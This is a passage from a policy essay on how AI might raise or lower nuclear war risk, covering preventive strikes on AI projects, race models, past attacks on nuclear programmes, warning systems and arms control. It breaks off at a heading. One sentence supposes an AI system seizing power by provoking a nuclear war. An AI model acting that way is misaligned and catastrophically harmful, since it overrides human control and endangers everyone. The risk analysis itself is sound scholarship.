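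These objections are strong reasons to doubt that MAIM is a reliable deterrent, but they are less reassuring about nuclear risk. If nothing short of nuclear weapons could do enough damage, most leaders would decide against a strike, but a desperate one might consider using them. One side could also easily cross an unclear threshold without realising.

Sabotage seems much more likely than bombing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race between the United States and China as a series of games. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and possible pre-emptive strikes add further instability. Sabotage need not lead to war. The Stuxnet computer virus, discovered in 2010, damaged roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran did not respond with a military attack. But an attacker that damaged a power grid along with a data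 centre could kill civilians, and the victim might not believe the damage was limited to AI.

Physical strikes have become easier to imagine. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what Balents calls the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres (*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, 2026). But Iran was retaliating during a war and hit countries without nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence about whether China or the United States would bomb the other's AI project in peacetime.

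In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official writing for CNAS, urged the US government to rehearse how, and at what point, it might act to prevent China from building AGI. He wanted it to consider strikes alongside diplomacy, spying and cyberattacks, and to take into account the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, makes this sound more like a plan than it was, but Stokes did treat preventive strikes on a nuclear-armed rival as an option worth studying.

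### When leaders might attack

The most detailed study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), a RAND working paper. The four variables it considers fit the bargaining model closely.

The first is the expected shift in power. Leaders are more likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country to develop AGI to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up.

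Leaders considering a preventive attack also have to believe that it would work. A reactor takes years to replace, but developers can copy a trained AI model to another site, and a strike on a data centre would not erase what the engineers know. If an attack delayed the rival by only six months, it would be worthwhile only if the attacker stood to lose very little.

The third variable is how much harm the attacker would suffer as a result of attacking. Nearly all of the harm from striking a nuclear-armed country would come from retaliation and escalation. Cyber sabotage carries less risk because the attacker may be able to deny responsibility, but it may also do less damage to the target.

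The last variable is whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Leaders who expect to be attacked or blackmailed once the rival is stronger have less to lose by fighting now. The political relationship therefore matters as much as the technology. Few British officials, for example, would want to bomb an American data centre, however capable its AI.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a country without it would have to act on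 a forecast, against an opponent that might soon be much stronger.

One counterexample is the American nuclear monopoly. Some Americans proposed a preventive war to preserve it, but the government let it end. A monopoly on AGI might seem more valuable, particularly if leaders expected it to protect their country from retaliation.

The study's first variable creates a problem for people who want governments to take AI seriously. Discussing the RAND study in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) observes that explaining AI's power to leaders may make them more likely to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue against racing. If Americans race because they think superintelligence would give the winner decisive military power, they should expect Chinese leaders to draw the same conclusion and take great risks to stop them.

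Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders would go that far. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and many policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project. The researchers also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over what looks like harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival.

They add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 instead of accepting a shift of power in its rival's favour. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Soviet missiles in Cuba were obviously weapons, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which left time for a settlement. It is unclear what would be equivalent to a blockade for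 a project whose main product is software, although cutting off its supply of chips comes closest.

Governments can make preventive attacks less tempting. The RAND study recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single strike could stop an AI project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on surviving the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first. A country that expects to remain safe even if a rival develops advanced AI first has little reason to start a war to prevent it.

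### Races in which fear does not deter

It might seem that leaders would avoid a race that could end in catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason why they may not. In the model, two countries are developing AGI, and the first to deploy it gets a prize worth V at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

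**deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D**

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A country prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π. But deployment is better than having no AGI only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because competition makes both countries rush into a gamble that leaves them worse off on average.

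For example, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy. The suicide region runs from 1.25 to 6.25 if a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20, and from 1.25 to 26.25 if the loss would be 100. A worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race, and it makes more of the outcomes disastrous.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If one country's restraint made the other more careful, the catastrophe terms would no longer cancel out. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models an earlier stage, when countries can still decide whether to race. According to Tan, cooperation in this model can be stable if the risk from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first.

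Tan models the deployment of AGI, not military attacks, but compares it with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a nuclear first strike normally gets peace, with a payoff of zero, so it strikes only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With the same numbers as before, increasing D, the cost of nuclear war, from 20 to 100 raises the threshold for a strike from 6.25 to 26.25. Fear of catastrophe deters a strike here because waiting avoids the catastrophe.

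An attack on a nuclear rival's AI project resembles this nuclear case if leaders think they can live with the rival's success. Suppose they think they can't, and put the harm from waiting at 4, a fifth of the harm from a nuclear war. The threshold then falls from 6.25 to (1 + 4 − 4)/0.8 = 1.25, the same as if nuclear war did no harm. Leaders may therefore take the risk even if they think losing the race would be less bad than nuclear war, as long as they think it would be as bad as the *chance* of nuclear war that comes with attacking.

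Better information about a rival's progress could either calm a race or make it more dangerous. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, because the leader could see that nobody was close behind. But the country in second place could also see when it was about to lose, which might provoke it to deploy AI recklessly or attack. This is a problem for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage depends on watching a rival closely.

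### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are the occasions when one country considered destroying another's nuclear programme.

| Attacker and target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | American officials considered a strike, possibly with Soviet help, but decided against it. China tested its first weapon in October 1964. |
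| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a small number | After border clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor. Iraq did not retaliate, but put more effort into a secret programme. |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Possibly enough material for one or two | The Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the Yongbyon reactor, but the two countries negotiated a freeze. |
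| Israel and Syria, 2007 | No | Israel destroyed a reactor, and Syria did not retaliate. |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. |

Attacks took place in three of the four cases in which the target had no nuclear weapons, and in neither of the two in which it did. These are well-known cases and not a complete list, so the proportions mean little. But the pattern fits the bargaining model and suggests that even a small arsenal discourages preventive attack. In 1969 the Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear program, although it was far stronger than China and had already been fighting it on the border.

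Countries can learn to live with a rival's nuclear deterrent, as the United States did with the Soviet Union's and China's. Leaders might not expect to be able to live with a rival's superintelligence, which could make them more willing to attack an AI project than a nuclear programme. However, an attack on an AI project would be less likely to succeed, because a nuclear programme depends on a few distinctive buildings while AI projects use many data centres. The damage would be harder to justify, because those data centres also serve hospitals and banks.

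### Added risk from power shifts and preventive attacks

AI adds to nuclear risk here by making great-power wars more common in general and by giving states a reason to attack AI projects. The risk from each needs to be calculated separately.

In the earlier estimate for escalation, 80% of nuclear risk came from deliberate use, mostly in conventional wars. Perhaps three-quarters of that, or 60% of the total, involves the United States, China or Russia. The rest involves countries such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose disputes depend less on a race for AI. If AI-driven shifts in power made great-power wars 1%, 5% or 20% more common, total nuclear risk would rise by 0.6%, 3% or 12%. Every input except the 80% is an illustrative assumption.

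The 2024 survey provides a partial check on the central figure of 3%. The experts' medians imply that if the chance of an invasion of Taiwan rose by a twentieth, from 25% to about 26%, total nuclear risk would rise by about 2%. Wars elsewhere could plausibly account for the rest. A much higher central figure would be hard to justify, since nuclear-armed states have so far accepted large changes in their relative power without fighting each other over them.

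The calculation for attacks on AI projects has four steps. A nuclear-armed state's leaders must come to believe that a nuclear-armed rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. They must then decide on a military attack, and the victim must retaliate with force. Finally, the fighting must lead to a nuclear catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. The first three columns give chances over about two decades, each assuming the previous step has happened.

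| Case | Belief in a decisive shift | Decision to attack | Military retaliation | Increase in nuclear risk if fighting follows | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1% | 50% | 200% | 0.1% |
| Central | 25% | 5% | 75% | 300% | 3% |
| High | 40% | 10% | 90% | 500% | 18% |

The chance that a leader believes AI will shift power decisively is well below half, because leaders disagree about AI. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But IAPS notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, and CNAS finds that AGI is not yet the main goal of AI developers there. Even a leader who believes in a decisive shift may think that a rival's lead will be brief, or that spies can steal the technology.

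The chance that leaders decide to attack is low because they have other options (for example, they could steal from a rival project, sabotage it or speed up their own), and because no government has preventively attacked the nuclear programme of a country known to have nuclear weapons. The figures for retaliation are higher than the historical cases suggest because the United States or China would be much more able to strike back than Iraq or Syria was.

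In the 2024 survey, a deadly conflict between Russia and the United States roughly tripled the estimated risk of nuclear catastrophe. Bombing a rival's territory to stop it from becoming dominant would probably be more dangerous than the average conflict of that kind, so the central case assumes that the risk quadruples instead. Once fighting begins, that raises an expert's starting estimate of 5% to 20%, and a superforecaster's from 1% to 4%.

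Together, the two calculations give an added risk of 0.7% in the low case, 6% in the central case and 30% in the high case. The high case would require a visible and very rapid improvement in one country's AI during a period of severe hostility, with no agreement on how to share or limit the benefits. These figures exclude wars in which AI has made a disarming strike possible, which are covered by the estimate for retaliatory forces. They also exclude any reduction in risk from AI that helps states make binding agreements.

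Preventive attacks on AI projects are a danger only while leaders can believe that one country is about to pull decisively ahead. In the table, this period lasts 20 years, starting around 2030. If it lasted only five years, the same total chances would raise the nuclear risk in each of those years by about four times as much. Once the race is over, the central figure should fall from 6%, but only to about 3%, because uneven growth could still cause great-power wars for the rest of the century.

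## Ways AI could lower nuclear risk

The estimates so far include only the wars that AI would cause. AI could also prevent wars, often with the same technology. Software that recognises a missile truck in a satellite image can help an inspector count trucks or a general destroy them.

### Better warnings and stronger networks

A warning system with fewer false alarms gives leaders fewer chances to start a war by mistake. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, Austin Long, a former official on the US Joint Staff, writes that AI could compare a suspected attack with records of past launches and with intelligence on whether the enemy has readied its forces. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. His judgement is informed, but he gives no error rates for either.

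Having several different AI models vote on each warning is a promising way to limit errors. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 32 specialists for NTI, suggest this in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three models wrongly reports an attack for one in 100 puzzling signals, and that the system raises an alarm only if at least two report an attack. If the models err independently, about 3 in 10,000 of these signals cause a false alarm. If all three share a fifth of their errors, about 22 do. Some sharing is likely, because all three would have to learn from the same scarce data. The vote would still be much better than a single model, which would raise 100 false alarms per 10,000 signals.

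Better warning systems could also increase nuclear risk. A government that waits out alarms because it distrusts its sensors might adopt launch on warning once it trusts them.

AI can also protect the networks that carry warnings and orders by finding security flaws and rerouting messages around damage. Leaders who expect to be able to give orders after an attack have less reason to launch early or to delegate the decision. This benefit reverses if AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. According to Shaw and colleagues, RAND researcher Edward Geist expects that feeding false data into an enemy's systems may become easier than detecting it. That would make warnings less reliable, although it would also help states hide their launchers.

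### Kreps's case for fewer misunderstandings

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the most ambitious argument that AI could make nuclear rivals safer, in her chapter of a RAND collection written with colleagues. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether a rival is arming for attack or defence assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival in turn. She blames this kind of uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

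AGI could reduce the uncertainty by serving as "cognitive infrastructure", a forecasting tool that shows leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do at home and abroad. Each government would run its own system, but they would all agree on how to test the systems and present the results. If rival governments' forecasts converged, those governments would be less likely to stumble into a war. Kreps therefore thinks that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She also thinks that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, secret progress.

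AI forecasts could help prevent wars that start because both sides are too optimistic, since a forecast that both trusted might bring their estimates close enough for a deal. But a declining state that attacks because of the commitment problem already understands its situation, and a more accurate forecast of its decline might make it attack sooner.

Little direct evidence supports Kreps's view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. AI can therefore correct some false beliefs, but the experiment didn't test whether it can do so when people suspect a hostile government has tampered with the model.

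Kreps also assumes that governments can observe roughly how much computing power their rivals use and how well their models perform. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection, expects unrestrained competition to make developers cut corners on safety. The collection's editors ask whether it would also make developers less open. If so, the speed Kreps wants would make it harder for governments to observe their rivals' progress, which the argument requires.

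Even accurate intelligence can be dangerous. A satellite image showing all of a rival's launchers in their garrisons is good evidence that no attack is coming, but it also shows where to strike them. Such intelligence makes war less likely only as long as the rival has enough weapons hidden from the images to retaliate.

AI might also help once a crisis has begun. Shaw and colleagues suggest that language models could look for settlements that negotiators had missed and predict how the other side would react to each. But models have given inconsistent advice in simulated crises. The benefit also depends on how leaders use the time they save. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, thought that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a course with "far more risks". A model that produces ten options in a minute is helpful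 if the president then has a day to compare them, but harmful if everyone expects an answer in the next minute.

### Checking arms agreements

Russia opposes intrusive inspections on its territory, so any early replacement for New START may have to do without them. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes that Russia and the United States keep the treaty's limits and check them from space. Each side would open its silo doors as the other's satellites passed over, and might mark its bombers and mobile launchers with codes. AI would help to identify and count the bombers. The precedent is SALT II, which was signed in 1979 but never ratified by the US Senate. Both countries observed it until 1986, using satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

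SALT II also suggests that much of the plan would work without AI. Russia has only about 60 bombers, which people can count. AI should be more useful where there is too much data for people to examine, such as images of traffic around warhead depots. In one project that Shaw and colleagues describe, machine learning found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people in the nuclear trade as earlier manual searches had. That is useful, but mainly for stopping new states from getting nuclear weapons.

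*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies a deeper obstacle. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Silos are an easy case because rivals already know where they are. Mobile launchers are much harder, since tracking good enough to verify a limit at all times would also be good enough to guide an attack. AI makes both verification and attack easier.

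Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One specialist interviewed for NTI imagined using them with electronic tags, which might confirm that warheads are in the declared area without disclosing their exact positions. The idea depends more on cryptography than on AI, so most of the benefit would belong in the baseline.

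Verification may not be the main problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations it already knows about. China refuses to negotiate over the size of its arsenal. Better monitoring lowers the risk of war only when governments want an agreement but distrust prevents them from reaching one.

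### Promises that a state could not break

AI might also be able to enforce agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries programming their automated armed forces to obey a treaty, or appointing a neutral "treaty bot" to enforce it. AI negotiators could also help the two sides reach terms. Each government could tell its negotiator the least it would accept, and the negotiators would then erase everything from memory except the final deal.

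Machines would address the commitment problem if they could hold a rising state to a deal that both sides preferred to war. The declining state would then have no reason to attack.

Nobody yet knows how to build such a system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, whose inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Each side would also have to be sure the other had not hidden a second force outside the treaty's control.

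The technology would be dangerous if states used it to make threats instead of agreements. A country could irrevocably commit itself to automatic retaliation against any nuclear attack, which might deter its enemies but would leave nobody able to stop a launch after a false alarm. Two countries could also commit never to back down over the same territory, with each learning of the other's commitment too late.

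### If nuclear rivalry ended

The protective effects above would make a war between rivals less likely, and AI might also end the rivalry itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid growth could ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse think explosive growth could make a global government more likely, either because one country or coalition came to dominate the rest or because the major powers agreed to it.

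At a yearly risk of 0.24%, the rate implied by the median expert in the 2024 survey, the total risk of nuclear war before 2100 is 16.5%. If there were a 10% chance that nuclear rivalry, and the risk with it, would end in 2060 (an illustrative assumption), the total would fall to 15.7%. This relative reduction of about 5% is as large as the increase from some of the harmful channels.

There are good reasons to doubt even a 10% chance. Prosperity would not settle a dispute like the one over Taiwan, which is mostly about sovereignty. It could also pay for far more weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a much larger industrial base could support much larger nuclear arsenals. A single country probably could not become dominant without a shift in power that might itself start a war. An order based on consent would avoid that danger, but rivals would need to trust each other before they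 could create it.

### When another catastrophe comes first

An AI catastrophe could also lower the probability of nuclear war, because nobody would be left to fight one. In a survey of AI researchers cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. If the chance is 10%, the AI catastrophe would happen in 2050, and the yearly rate of nuclear risk is the same as before, the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 falls from 16.5% to 15.5%. It falls because in a tenth of futures, no nuclear war could happen after 2050.

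An AI catastrophe that came first would lower the estimated risk of nuclear war without making anyone safer. Epidemiologists call this a competing risk. A fatal heart attack, for example, removes any chance that the patient will later die of cancer. If researchers learned to control advanced AI, the estimated risk of nuclear war would rise again by one percentage point, even though the world had become much safer.

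The AI catastrophe does not count as a benefit in the estimate below, because added risk concerns the yearly rate of nuclear catastrophe, while the AI catastrophe in this example only reduces the number of years in which a nuclear catastrophe could happen.

Most AI catastrophes would probably not end the danger of nuclear war. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the LEAP surveys, could leave most nuclear weapons intact and under the control of governments under extreme strain, which might make war more likely. If an AI system seized power by provoking a nuclear war, that war would count toward the total risk of nuclear war.

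### Whether AI helps or harms overall

Nobody knows whether AI will raise or lower nuclear risk overall. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable did not agree, and Rendall and colleagues think AGI's overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict. Kreps expects AGI to be stabilising if it arrives quickly and openly, while Brundage expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster. Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI implies a fairly small effect in either direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they count engineered pandemics and other new weapons as well as nuclear war.

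Long is optimistic about well-defined tasks such as maintenance and warning, while Brundage is pessimistic about the race to build the most capable systems. These are partly different questions, so both could be right.

Over the next decade or two, AI seems more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. One state can cause most of the harm alone, by deploying bad software or frightening a rival, but arms agreements, shared forecasts and binding commitments require rivals to cooperate. Better warning and stronger networks are exceptions, since a state can adopt them alone and they make its enemies safer too. In the longer term, binding agreements or an end to nuclear rivalry might outweigh all the harms. But those benefits are the most speculative, and a breakthrough in finding submarines could raise the risk in later decades.

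### How much risk AI might remove

The table gives the cut in the yearly rate of nuclear catastrophe from each kind of protective effect.

| Protective effect | Small benefit | Central | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inadvertent wars | 8% × 5% = 0.4% | 20% × 15% = 3% | 50% × 30% = 15% |
| Fewer deliberate wars | 92% × 0.5% = 0.5% | 80% × 2.5% = 2% | 50% × 10% = 5% |
| New arms agreements and commitments | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 10% × 20% = 2% | 20% × 25% = 5% |
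| **Total added risk** | **−1.4%** | **−7%** | **−25%** |

In the first two rows, the first number is the share of nuclear risk from that kind of war, inferred from the 2024 survey. The second is an illustrative assumption about the proportion of those wars that AI would prevent. In the central case, AI prevents 15% of inadvertent wars through better warning and stronger networks, slightly less than the 20% increase assumed for AI errors and cyberattacks. Someone who shares Long's view of AI warning software could reasonably swap the two figures. The figure for deliberate wars is much lower because preventing them depends on leaders taking good advice in a crisis, and there is almost no evidence that AI would provide it.

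The third row multiplies the chance that AI enables a major agreement that would not otherwise exist by how much that agreement would reduce the risk. The central 20% is the median expert's estimate for a treaty to replace New START, and the other numbers in the row are illustrative. Adding the rows counts a few prevented wars twice, but this overstates the benefit by less than two percentage points even in the large case.

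For AI to reduce nuclear risk by a large amount, nuclear states would have to test warning software thoroughly, fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them, and use AI to reach agreements they could not reach today. The totals exclude the possible end of nuclear rivalry, which any calculation should count separately. The benefits from better warning could begin around 2030, as states modernise their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The benefits from agreements would probably take longer, because governments would have to trust the technology before relying on it for their security.

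## Whether the risk peaks before transformative AI arrives

AI's effects on nuclear risk would arrive at different times. Faulty warning software could cause a war in the early 2030s, but the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike would take until at least the mid-2030s to build. Anyone adding up these effects needs some idea of how the yearly risk might rise and fall over the century.

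### The area under the curve

Imagine a graph with the years to 2100 along the bottom and the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe up the side. The area under the line, A, is close to the cumulative risk, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period. The exact relation is:

**cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−A)**

If the yearly risk were a constant 0.2% (an invented figure), the area under the risk curve over 74 years would be 14.8%, and the cumulative risk of at least one catastrophe would be 13.8%. The area is larger because it counts futures with two catastrophes twice.

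A brief spike can add as much risk as a long, low rise. If the yearly risk is 0.2%, doubling it for five years adds one percentage point to the sum of the yearly risks (0.2% × 5), and so does a 10% increase that lasts 50 years (0.02% × 50). But the two call for different responses. A submarine that takes 11 years to build is a sensible response to a rise that lasts until 2100, but it would be finished too late to help with a spike in 2032.

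Four shapes cover most of what researchers expect:

- a peak before AGI, while governments are unsure how close their rivals are and fear that time is running out;
- a peak just after one country obtains AGI, before it has built the weapons that AGI makes possible;
- a lasting rise, because AI leaves nuclear forces permanently easier to find;
- little change, because deterrence holds or leaders ignore the whole matter.

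A peak just after AGI could still come before transformative AI, because AI is transformative by definition only once it has changed the balance of power. The shapes can also combine. For example, attacks on AI projects might be most likely around 2035, while errors in warning software continue at the same rate for decades.

### The danger before AGI

In a 2025 collection that she and colleagues wrote for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that governments are most likely to misread each other in the uncertain years before AGI. She worries especially that slow, fragmented progress could produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that might fail unpredictably.

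The commitment problem could make this period worse, because a declining government may think it is running out of time to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race would leave less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements.

But uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, think a country with a temporary lead would not know how large it was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to do anything drastic. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the blog AI Prospects, likewise argues that persistent uncertainty makes bids for dominance risky and encourages cooperation. Doubts about success discourage a country from planning an attack but do not remove its fear of being attacked, so uncertainty before AGI is more likely to make crises worse than to cause a planned war.

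A closing window matters only if a government notices it in time. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, points out that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Progress over months to years would give China a motive and enough time to act.

Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These guesses imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The chance of nuclear war would be far lower, because Delaney considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes. The confrontation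 might also come after AGI, since China would be trying to stop superintelligence.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be such a window. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that AI will advance in many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others, so neither country will ever face a single moment of defeat. He observes that neither government acts as though it faces one now. This is a good reason to doubt that either would plan an attack, but a weaker reason to dismiss Kreps's concern, because two governments can misread each other during gradual progress too.

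### The danger just after AGI

AGI could design a new weapon long before anyone could use it. James Fearon notes that engineering, production and training all come between an idea and its military use. Karl Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. During those years, the country without AGI would have some idea of what was coming and could still fight, while the country with AGI would know that its rival might catch up. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which also points to a peak at this stage.

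How high the risk peaks depends on how far apart the leading countries are in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI rapidly improved itself. He also imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so none would have a monopoly to protect. Delaney adds that China might steal the best American models, although its shortage of chips could still hold it back.

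Pimpale estimates the American lead at about seven months, which seems to support Vaynman and Volpe. But if AI made research ten times as fast, that lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that kind of acceleration is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, total research effort would grow much faster. They think this would be enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

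To show what that would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 squeezed into a decade. The United States bombs Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum in 20 minutes. History would take the same course if people also thought and organised ten times as fast. But they would not, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

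Countermeasures could fall behind in the same way. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. Suppose that, at today's pace, a country would need 12 years of research and eight years of construction before it could track a rival's submarines. The rival needs 11 years to build a submarine that can evade the new sensors, the same time as the first Columbia-class boat. Both start today. (Apart from the 11 years, the numbers are invented.)

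| What AI makes ten times faster | Threat ready after | Countermeasure ready after | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 11 years | 9 years to spare |
| The attacker's research | 9.2 years | 11 years | Exposed for 1.8 years |
| The attacker's research, if the threat needs no construction | 1.2 years | 11 years | Exposed for 9.8 years |
| The attacker's research and construction | 2 years | 11 years | Exposed for 9 years |
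| Both countries' research and construction | 2 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years to spare |

Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues object that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this, since they expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Finding submarines at sea is probably such a field. In the example, slow construction cuts the period of exposure from nine years to less than two. Some exposure remains because slow construction also delays the defender, and any delay in noticing the threat would prolong it.

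### A lasting rise, or little change

If AI made nuclear weapons permanently easier to find, the yearly risk might never fall back to its old level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nuclear powers would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Every crisis for the rest of the century would then be more dangerous.

The rise would last, however, only if methods for finding weapons stayed ahead of methods for hiding them. Fearon expects threatened states to keep finding countermeasures, though he warns that this arms race could bring its own dangers. A series of temporary rises seems more likely than one permanent increase.

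Fearon also comes closest among the contributors to predicting little change. He thinks AGI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and he worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological weapons.

Leaders might also ignore AGI or see no reason to fight over it. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to be better at applying the technology. An attack on those companies would then destroy research that China hoped to copy.

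This could change quickly if leaders changed their minds. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a race to AGI. Participants' views on how much the first country to get there would gain influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Mueller likewise thinks that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is approaching.

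### How soon AGI might arrive

The contributors to the RAND and Perry World House collection disagree about both the timing of AGI and the main danger.

| Contributor | When AGI might arrive | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | 2040–2055 | Uncertainty before AGI |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | A race that encourages carelessness and sudden crises |
| Fearon | No forecast | Terrorism and mass manipulation |
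| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Leaders who believe a rival is about to pull ahead |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Military AI that other countries cannot tell apart from civilian AI |

Opinion in late 2026 is at least as divided. Rendall and colleagues reported in October that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. They also cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

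The risk before AGI depends heavily on these dates. If AGI arrives in 2047 instead of 2030, the period before it lasts about 21 years instead of four, so the same increase in yearly risk would add about five times as much to the total. If AGI is already here, any peak before it has passed without a nuclear war.

The length of this period is also central to the disagreement between Kreps, who wants fast and open progress, and Brundage, who fears the consequences of haste. Halving the period before AGI would reduce the total risk added over that period only if moving faster less than doubled the risk added each year. Neither contributor estimates this trade-off.

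### The Rideout strategy

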